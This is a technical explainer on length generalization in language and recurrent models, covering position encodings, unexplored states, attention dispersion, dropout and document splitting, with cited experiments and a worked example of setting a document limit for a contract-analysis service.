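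Some developers now apply YaRN to only some of a model's layers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending a model from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. Some of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so a longer text brings them no new distances. The developers therefore slowed the rotation only in the layers that attend to the whole text, as the developers of Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 had done. This worked better than slowing it in every layer. A version that kept its original rotation in every layer collapsed past 32,000 tokens, although it had gone through the extension training too.

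Olmo Hybrid's developers also tried removing RoPE while extending the context, and this version did better than YaRN at the longest lengths tested. They attribute this partly to the model's recurrent layers, which track word order without a position signal, so the result may not apply to ordinary transformers.

Training can also cover unfamiliar positions without using longer texts. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) randomizes position numbers during training. In three sets of tests on inputs beyond the trained length, average scores rose from 59.3 with ordinary YaRN training to 72.7, from 38.2 to 43.8, and from 78.3 to 91.4. The gains are good evidence that unfamiliar positions caused part of the drop. Scores still tended to fall as inputs got longer, so something else probably contributed too.

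The company's bundles are shorter than the longest texts used to pretrain a model such as Qwen3, so the longest distances within them are more likely to have been rare in training than absent.

### States that short texts never produce

Recurrent models have no softmax over earlier tokens and usually no position signal, yet many of them also fail on long texts. Their fixed-size memory, called the state, is a block of numbers that they update with each token:

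new state = A × old state + B × new token

output = C × new state

Training determines how the model sets A, B and C. In principle it can repeat this update forever.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied several recurrent models, including two versions of Mamba, and found that prediction errors often rose sharply beyond the training length. Their unexplored states hypothesis is that this happens because long texts lead to states that never arose in training. Each training text starts from a state of all zeros and ends after perhaps 2,048 tokens, so the model is trained only on states it can reach within that length. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the numbers in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

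Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that more training made an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model worse at handling texts longer than the 1,024-token sequences it was trained on. Copies saved early in training handled longer texts well. Failures appeared only after the model had trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size, or about 13 billion tokens. They argue that with that much training, the model overfits to the states that short texts produce. Engineers who test long inputs only early in training could miss this failure.

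To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained finished models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the pretraining budget, with sequences no longer than before. They changed only the starting state:

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still failed | Still failed |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still failed |
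| Final state from a different text | Worked to 32,000 tokens | Worked to 32,000 | Worked to 32,000 |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Worked to 32,000 tokens | Worked to 32,000 | Worked to 32,000 |

The repair worked better when the starting states were closer to real ones. Starting from a state borrowed from an unrelated text, a method called State Passing, worked about as well as starting from one from earlier in the same text. The models apparently needed training on realistic states, rather than on long documents as such. With 500 training steps, State Passing extended the range of good predictions from 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

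A model could keep its prediction error low on long texts by ignoring everything but the last 2,000 tokens, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested tasks that need distant text. They fine-tuned a 780-million-parameter model on sequences of 2,048 tokens, starting it from noise matched to real states, and it found a five-digit number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. Results were weaker on copying, where small models trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of the characters right at length 300 without State Passing and 47% with it. Changing the starting state doesn't increase how much a fixed-size state can hold.

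The hypothesis may also explain why the recurrent networks in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment still worked on series twice as long as those in training. The networks only had to track a remainder, such as 0 or 1, so longer series probably led to states they had already reached in training.

Two measurements can reveal the problem. Engineers can plot the size of the state against position to see whether it keeps changing past the training length. A large state is not necessarily a fault, because the models repaired with State Passing had larger states at almost every position. Engineers can also measure how much the model's predictions change when the distant beginning of a text is removed, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call Effective Remembrance. It runs from 0, if removing the beginning changes nothing, to 1, if the two predictions have nothing in common. It should normally be low for the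 start of a long text, but it was high in the failing models. Effective Remembrance can also be used with transformers.

### When attention becomes too concentrated

Unusual values in the input can cause the opposite of dispersion. If the top item leads every other item by at least Δ, then at θ = 1

top item's weight ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−Δ))

Adding items raises n and tends to lower the weight. An extreme value can raise Δ, which pushes the weight toward 1 and leaves almost none for the other items.

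In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to decide whether every number in a list was positive. The training lists had at most 40 numbers, most of them between −2 and 2. The models still did well on much longer lists, but when a list contained a number as large as 70, they gave that number nearly all their attention and answered as if it were the only number in the list. They could still correctly label the individual numbers in these lists as positive or negative, so the failure was in combining that information. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, handled large numbers but not lists longer than those in its training.

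*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025), from the same group, measured how concentrated attention was by calculating an effective context size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. It equals n when attention is spread evenly over n items and 1 when a single item gets all of it. The prompts contained worked examples of a simple function, followed by a new input. The training inputs lay between −1 and 1. When the new input could lie between −9 and 9, the effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8, although the number and range of the examples had not changed.

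However, flattening the attention did not restore accuracy, either in finished models or in models trained that way from the start. The concentrated attention may be only part of the cause, or a symptom of something else. Another part of the cause was the final step of the calculation, which rescales the model's internal numbers and so limits how large an answer can be. Removing that step and retraining did not help either. A higher temperature may therefore not restore accuracy in other models with highly concentrated attention.

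The best temperature can depend on what has changed. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, studied a simplified transformer that solves linear regression from examples. They showed that its average squared error is a/τ² − b/τ + c, where τ is the temperature and a, b and c depend on the model and the test data. When a and b are positive, the error is smallest at τ = 2a/b. In the last section's regression example, larger inputs made the estimates four times too large, so raising τ about fourfold would roughly correct them. Countering dispersion instead requires a lower temperature. Demir and Doğan also improved the answers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B by adjusting the temperature when some examples in the prompt were misleading.

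### Matching signs to causes

Flat attention is the most ambiguous sign. Dispersion produces it, but so can a failed attention sink at unfamiliar distances. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that attention tended to collapse beyond the trained length even in models with no explicit position encoding, because those models form position signals of their own and the signals go out of range. Flat attention in one layer can also reduce the differences between scores in the next, so the layer where engineers notice the problem may not be where it began. Tests that change one thing and check the answer are more reliable than plots of attention weights, but even their results can have more than one explanation:

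| What engineers observe | Likely mechanism | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy divided by log n rises as items are added, and the needle score falls | Attention dispersion | Unfamiliar distances; for tallies, a rise in entropy may be correct behavior |
| Scaling up the scores restores accuracy, with text and positions unchanged | Attention dispersion | Unfamiliar angles had weakened the scores |
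| A short prompt fails when the question's position numbers are moved far away | Untrained distances | Distances that were rare in training; the unusual gap in numbering |
| Weight on the first token drops once the prompt passes the trained length | Untrained distances | Heads have found relevant text and moved weight to it |
| A head's preference between two tokens reverses with distance | A weakness of RoPE | It can happen at trained distances too, so it doesn't show missing coverage |
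| A recurrent model's state keeps changing past the trained length | Unexplored states | Harmless if training included such states |
| Removing the distant beginning of a text changes the prediction greatly | Unexplored states, in a recurrent model | The beginning held information that the answer needs |
| Effective context size falls close to 1 | Input values outside the trained range | Correct behavior for a lookup question |
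| The answer is right until it stops at a familiar length | A learned habit of writing short answers | A limit on output tokens |

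## Choosing a remedy and setting a limit on use

Once the company's engineers have a likely cause for the drop, they can choose a repair that addresses it. Some repairs take minutes and others take weeks, and most of them can make something else worse:

| Likely cause | Remedy | Main cost | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Change the setting or shorten the prompt | A few minutes of work | The model now receives sizes that nobody has tested |
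| Accumulated mistakes | Process documents in small groups and add up the results with code | More calls to the model | Some answers depend on documents in different groups |
| Irrelevant documents | A better search step that passes on fewer documents | Building and maintaining the search | The search leaves out the document that holds the answer |
| Sizes that were missing or rare in training | Train on more large bundles | New data, computing time and a full retest | Other gaps remain, or other skills get worse |
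| Too much training on short inputs | Dropout, or a copy of the model saved earlier in training | More training runs | Lower accuracy at familiar sizes |
| Unfamiliar distances or thin attention | Change the position signal, as STRING does, or the attention scores, as adaptive temperature does | Access to the model's code | Gains vary widely between tasks |
| Any of these, until a repair works | A limit on bundle size | Requests that the company has to refuse or split | The limit is too high for some customers or questions |

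The engineers should check truncation first because it takes almost no effort to fix. They can also limit the number of inputs the same day and raise the limit later if another repair works.

### Building rare cases on purpose

If the retraining test points to missing coverage, the company needs more large bundles, but collecting bundles at random would be slow. In the invented training table, one prompt in 100 has 16 or more documents. At that rate, the company would have to collect about 50,000 bundles to get 500 of that size, and it might still not get one with 40 documents.

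Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, decided what each rare training example should look like before generating it. They trained a small transformer to run programs in MicroPy, a simplified programming language. At each step, the model reads the program, the current values and the unfinished function calls, and writes the result of one operation. Software then deletes the finished work to keep the prompt short. Some training examples came from random programs, which are varied but rarely produce unusual arrangements of unfinished calls. For the others, the researchers chose an arrangement, generated a program that would produce it, ran the program and kept only the step where the arrangement occurred.

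The random programs in training ran for at most 128 steps. The model then ran 252 programs written by people, such as one that multiplies binary numbers, without producing a wrong token. The longest took 7,552 steps, almost 60 times the training maximum. However, the prompt for each step never exceeded 2,197 tokens, well within the 4,096 allowed in training.

When Xu and colleagues sampled two rare cases less heavily for training, the model failed on both. In one, it had to write a list of 52 entries in a single step, more than it had ever written in one step of training. It wrote 107 tokens correctly, named the wrong object, and then wrote the remaining 200 or so correctly. An automatic format check would have missed the mistake because the output was in a valid format. In the other case, a program called functions that take no inputs, and the model made seven mistakes around those calls.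 A model deliberately trained on both cases handled both correctly. These two examples were selected, so they show what a gap in coverage can do but not how often it causes failures. A request for 40 lease end dates could fail in the same way, with one date copied from the wrong contract.

The company can plan its new bundles in the same order. Its engineers might first decide they need 18 scanned documents from a law firm, with the answer in the last third, and then assemble a real bundle that fits. Somebody still has to write a realistic question and check the answer. Joining several small bundles takes less work, but it gives the model no practice at combining facts from different files. Planning also can't fill a gap that nobody thought of. MicroPy has a small, fixed set of operations that the researchers designed themselves, but no such list exists for customers' files.

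### Fine-tuning on several images at once

Das and colleagues used planned examples to repair a model that reads images. They took a public collection of photographs in which people had labeled the objects, and used software to combine the photographs into about 197,000 examples of 2 to 10 images each. In each example, the model had to count objects, list them, find the object that all the images share, or find the odd one out. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these examples and about 580,000 more from its original multi-image training, using eight high-end processors.

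After the new training, accuracy rose from 9% to 45.8% on counting questions with four objects spread over four of a prompt's seven images. Seven images is within the new training range, so this result doesn't show that the model can handle more images than it was trained on. Some of the gain may come from practice at counting in general, because no comparison model was trained on the same tasks with fewer images.

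Training on one task harmed others. A version with 0.5 billion parameters, trained only on counting, improved at counting from 29.7% to 39.4% but fell from 44.7% to 35.8% at finding the shared object. Training on all four tasks together improved all four. But on the counting questions of a separate benchmark, this small model stayed at about 21%, while a version with 7 billion parameters rose from 24.8% to 35.9%. If the company adds only large bundles with tally questions, it should expect some loss on lookups. It should test on real customer questions as well as its own constructed ones.

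### How long the training examples must be

The company wants to know whether training on 40 documents would prepare the model for 60. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* gives a mathematical answer for very simple transformers. Suppose a one-layer model computes its answer from an average over the tokens it attends to. If 37% of 10,000 tokens are of one kind, the average is the same as for 100 tokens of which 37 are of that kind. A model that is right on every 100-token input must therefore be about right on the 10,000-token input too. In general, the training inputs are long enough when every longer input has a short counterpart for which the model computes nearly the same result.

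The main theorem assumes that the model's error is at most ε on every input of up to N tokens. The error on inputs of any length is then of the same order as ε, provided that N is of the order of the larger of these two quantities:

2^(p/γ) and L² × Δ⁷ × V⁶ × τ² / ε²

In the first quantity, p is the numerical precision in bits and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores. In the second, L measures the size of the model's parameters, Δ is the number of positions after which its position signal repeats, V is the number of different tokens, and τ is the distance up to which the model tracks exact positions. When the second quantity is larger, halving the acceptable error quadruples the required length, and doubling Δ multiplies it by 128.

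Engineers can't use this formula to calculate a training length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, V⁶ alone is 10³⁰. The theorem gives a sufficient length, but a much shorter one may work. The paper also covers only models with one or two layers, and for two layers the bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's parameters. The direction of each effect may still carry over to larger models. In the paper's experiments with small models, the error on long inputs leveled off as the inputs grew. It leveled off at a lower value after training on longer sequences, and at a higher value when the task had a longer repeating pattern or a more complicated rule.

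The formula may also explain why tallies are difficult. The theorem assumes a fixed acceptable error, but for an exact count that error shrinks as the bundle grows. To count the expiring contracts exactly, a model that estimates their share must be accurate to within half a contract, which is 1.25% of 40 contracts but only 0.125% of 400. Under this bound, no single training length is enough for exact tallies of every size, though training on moderately large bundles may be enough for lookups.

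### Too much training, weight decay and dropout

Adding data may not be enough if the training procedure fits the model too closely to short inputs. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that recurrent models got worse at long texts as training continued. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues found the same in transformers (*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, 2026). They trained 400-million-parameter models on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on RULER tasks two to four times as long.

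One version used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. Its performance on the longer tasks peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at about 44,000 steps and was 55% higher. By the end of training, at around 80,000 steps, the score had fallen to almost half that peak. Engineers who keep only the final copy of a model may therefore discard a better one. They can save copies during training and run the sweep on several of them.

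Dropout worked better than removing weight decay. During training, dropout sets a random share of the numbers inside the model to zero and scales up the rest, so that the model can't rely on any single number. Most software applies dropout before a normalization step, which rescales each list of numbers to a standard size. Dropout increases the list's size on average, so normalization shrinks the numbers more in training than in use, when dropout is off. As a result, the later layers receive different values in use from the ones they trained on. Vasylenko and colleagues avoided most of this mismatch by applying dropout after normalization. They also developed a version called VPAD, which adjusts the remaining numbers so that their spread also stays closer to what it would be without dropout.

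They tested these methods on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that had trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. They first restricted the layers that use RoPE to the nearest 4,000 tokens, and then trained the model on 1 billion more tokens without making the sequences longer. These are the RULER scores, with a dropout rate of 30%:

| Extra training | 4K (trained length) | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
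| None | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without weight decay or dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

With dropout after normalization, the model also found a single hidden fact every time in texts of 256,000 tokens, 64 times the trained length. But every form of dropout lowered the RULER score at the trained length. VPAD lowered it by 5.7 points and raised the score at twice that length by 53.2 points, so the average over all requests would improve only if more than about a tenth of them were twice the trained length. A dropout rate of 10% lowered the score at the trained length by only about three points, but the score at 16,000 tokens was 5.9.

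Weight decay made no difference in this short round of extra training, so turning it off while fine-tuning may not help the company much. Dropout is more promising, including for prompts with many labeled letters. On a test of learning from examples in the prompt, a VPAD model trained on 8,000-token inputs scored 58.3 at that length and 68.4 at 256,000 tokens. Adding attention scaling raised these scores to 62.5 and 76.6, which suggests that dropout and scaling address different problems. None of these experiments varied the number of documents at a fixed length.

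### Splitting 40 documents into groups of ten

The company can also leave the model unchanged and give it only as many documents at a time as it handles well. If a customer submits 40 documents, software can divide them into four groups of ten, ask the same question about each group and combine the answers.

For a tally, ordinary code adds up the four counts. This removes any extra loss caused by the large bundle, but mistakes on individual contracts still accumulate. A model that reads 99% of contracts correctly reads all 40 correctly only 67% of the time, the same as the error-accumulation baseline for a single prompt. To do better, the company has to make each reading more accurate, for example by reading every contract twice and sending disagreements to a person.

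For a lookup, only one group contains the lease, so the model should reply that it can't find the lease in each of the other three. The company's archived bundles all came with a correct answer, so the model may never have been trained to give that reply. If it invents an answer for 5% of the groups that have none, about 14% of lookups will return at least one false answer. The engineers should add training examples with no answer, or require the model to quote the passage it relied on for each answer so that code can check that the passage exists.

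Splitting does the most damage when an answer depends on several documents together. Suppose a lease in the first group ends in 2027, and a letter in the fourth group extends it by two years. The model answers 2027 from the first group, which is correct for those documents, and finds an extension in the fourth group but no date to add it to. If the software forms the groups at random, two particular documents land in the same group only 23% of the time, and three particular documents only 5%.

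The company can make sure that every pair of documents appears together in at least one call. The software divides the 40 documents into eight blocks of five and sends every possible pair of blocks as a group of ten. This takes 28 calls instead of four, and the model reads each document seven times. Covering every set of three documents in groups of ten would take at least 83 calls. If file names or dates show which documents are related, such as a lease and its amendments, keeping those together usually takes fewer calls.

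The model can also write short notes on the dates, parties and references to other documents in each group, and then answer the question from all the notes. The final prompt is short, but it contains notes on 40 documents, so its input count may again be beyond the training range. The engineers need to run a separate sweep for this final step. The notes can also omit a detail that matters.

Das and colleagues tried a partial form of splitting inside the model. In the later layers, they stopped each image's tokens from attending to other images, while text tokens could still attend to everything. In the version with 0.5 billion parameters, this restriction cut computation by 81%, and the average score on the four tasks was 49.4 with it and 45.5 without it. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, the average was lower with the restriction, at 46.4 compared with 54.7. The restricted models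 also had fewer trained parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the restriction's effect.

### Models that split problems themselves

The experiment in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, in which a model that reasoned in one continuous text failed on solutions longer than 595 tokens, also included a recursive model. This model opens a fresh context for each part of a problem and passes only the answer back. It trained on the same expressions as the continuous model. The answer was always a single digit, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time:

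| Length of the full solution, relative to 595 tokens | One continuous text | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The recursive model did well because most parts of a long problem were no longer than the parts it had seen in training. In the farthest group, some individual parts were longer than any in training, and its accuracy fell too. The company would face the same problem if one group of ten contained several very long contracts, so its software has to limit the number of tokens in each group as well as the number of documents.

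Separate contexts also kept misleading clues away from the model. In one experiment, the researchers made a value from an earlier part of the solution always equal the final answer in the training problems, then broke that link in the test problems. The continuous model copied the earlier value in 92.7% of cases and was right in only 7.0%. The recursive model, which didn't have that value in its context while solving other parts, was right in 87.3%. Within the training range, the two models did about equally well, so a company whose users submit only small bundles would gain little from splitting them.

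The experiment is encouraging for tallies, which can be split into separate parts just as arithmetic can. Once (3 + 4) has been worked out, the rest of the calculation uses only its value. The experiment is weaker evidence for questions about leases and amendments, because nobody can say in advance which details of a contract will be relevant to a letter in another group.

### Choosing the maximum number of documents

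To set a limit, the engineers need the support table, the results of the sweep and a decision about how many wrong answers the company can accept. Suppose it requires 90% accuracy for lookups and 85% for tallies, and tests 400 bundles at each size. In this invented example, the figure in brackets is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval:

| Documents in the test bundle | Training prompts in that band | Lookups right | Tallies right |
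|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,000 | 97% (95%) | 95% (92%) |
| 10 | 2,300 | 96% (94%) | 90% (87%) |
| 15 | 600 | 95% (92%) | 84% (80%) |
| 20 | 100 | 91% (88%) | 70% (65%) |
| 25 | 0 | 82% (78%) | 51% (46%) |

The limit should be the largest size at which the lower end of the interval still meets the requirement, as long as every smaller size meets it too. That gives 15 documents for lookups and 10 for tallies. The lookup score at 20 documents is above 90%, but with 400 bundles the true value could easily be 88%.

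The engineers should base the limit on measured accuracy and use the support table to judge how far to trust that measurement. In the earlier example, one insurance company supplied 82 of the 100 largest training bundles. A good score at 18 documents may hold only for customers like that one, so the engineers should test other customers separately at sizes with little support. They shouldn't reject a size just because it was missing from training, since some models, such as Fast3R, perform well with more inputs than they were trained on.

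The software should count documents and tokens before it calls the model, and before any step that might truncate the prompt. If a bundle is above the limit, the software can refuse it, split it, or answer with a warning that the result is less reliable. Refusing is safest when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, as with a legal deadline, but it leaves the customer without an answer. Splitting suits tallies and simple lookups. A warning lets customers decide whether to rely on the answer, though some will ignore it. The company has to add the warning itself, because most models don't indicate that they received too many items.

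A limit can also be impractical because it affects too much of the work. If half of the bundles that users submit exceed a limit of 15 documents, the limit would affect about half of the company's work, which is a good reason to pay for more training data. If only 2% exceed it, a person could handle them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from inside the model

A document count won't catch an input that is unusual in some other way. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a detector that looks at the model's internal numbers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild those numbers from a few active features out of a large set. An unfamiliar input should be harder to rebuild, or should need more features and rarer ones. The researchers combine both signs into an energy score:

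energy = rebuilding error ÷ typical error + the sum over active features of strength × log((1 − p) / p)

Here p is the share of training examples on which a feature was active. At equal strength, a feature active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 to the score, and one active on 0.1% adds 6.9.

They tested the score mainly on text with typing errors, using a small model trained on clean children's stories. The average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 when half the words had an error. With errors in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the detector would miss many such inputs or raise many false alarms. The overlap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data probably included many typing errors.

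Suresh and colleagues also studied differences in writing style and noisy transcripts of speech. They did not test whether the score detects prompts that are too long or have too many items, and they chose typing errors that left the length of the text unchanged. The score may not work for large bundles. In a bundle of 40 ordinary letters, each letter may look entirely familiar, so an average over all the tokens could stay normal even when the model fails to combine the letters. A count of the distinct features in the bundle would probably rise, but it would also rise for a large bundle that the model handles well, because more letters cover more subjects.

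Counting documents is exact and takes almost no computation, so the company should use the count to check a bundle's size. An energy score might be useful as a second check, for example to catch badly scanned letters in a bundle of eight. Before using it, the engineers should compare the scores of right and wrong answers among bundles of the same size. If the two groups have similar scores, the energy score adds no useful information beyond the count. To compute it, the engineers also need access to the model's internal numbers and a sparse autoencoder that fits their fine-tuned version.

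The score may also help select training data. In the experiment with children's stories, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring tenth of the examples took two-thirds as many steps as fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth to reach the same error. The company could use the score to decide which of its unlabeled bundles to label first.

### Checks after a repair

After any repair, the engineers should repeat the whole sweep with the same prompts and sizes, using bundles that were not used to train the model or choose the remedy. Testing only at 40 documents could miss a new weakness at 25. They should include the usual file order, both kinds of question and several types of customer, then recalculate the limits from the new results.

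The engineers need to test more small bundles than before, because a small loss in accuracy there can affect more customers than a large gain elsewhere. If accuracy on five-document bundles is about 95%, they need roughly 1,100 test bundles for each version of the model to measure a change to within two percentage points. Giving both versions the same bundles makes the comparison more precise. They should also test tasks the repair was not meant to affect, because it can lower those scores too. For example, extra training on conversations lowered Olmo's scores on general knowledge.

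Finally, the engineers should test bundles just larger than the new training maximum. If that maximum is 40 documents, they should try 41, 45 and 50. Accuracy may decline gradually, but small models copying strings and counting stones on a Go board have dropped from perfect accuracy to zero just one step past their training range. If the company's model behaves like that, one extra attachment could make a bundle fail completely, so the software has to count every attachment and the limit should be a few documents below 40.
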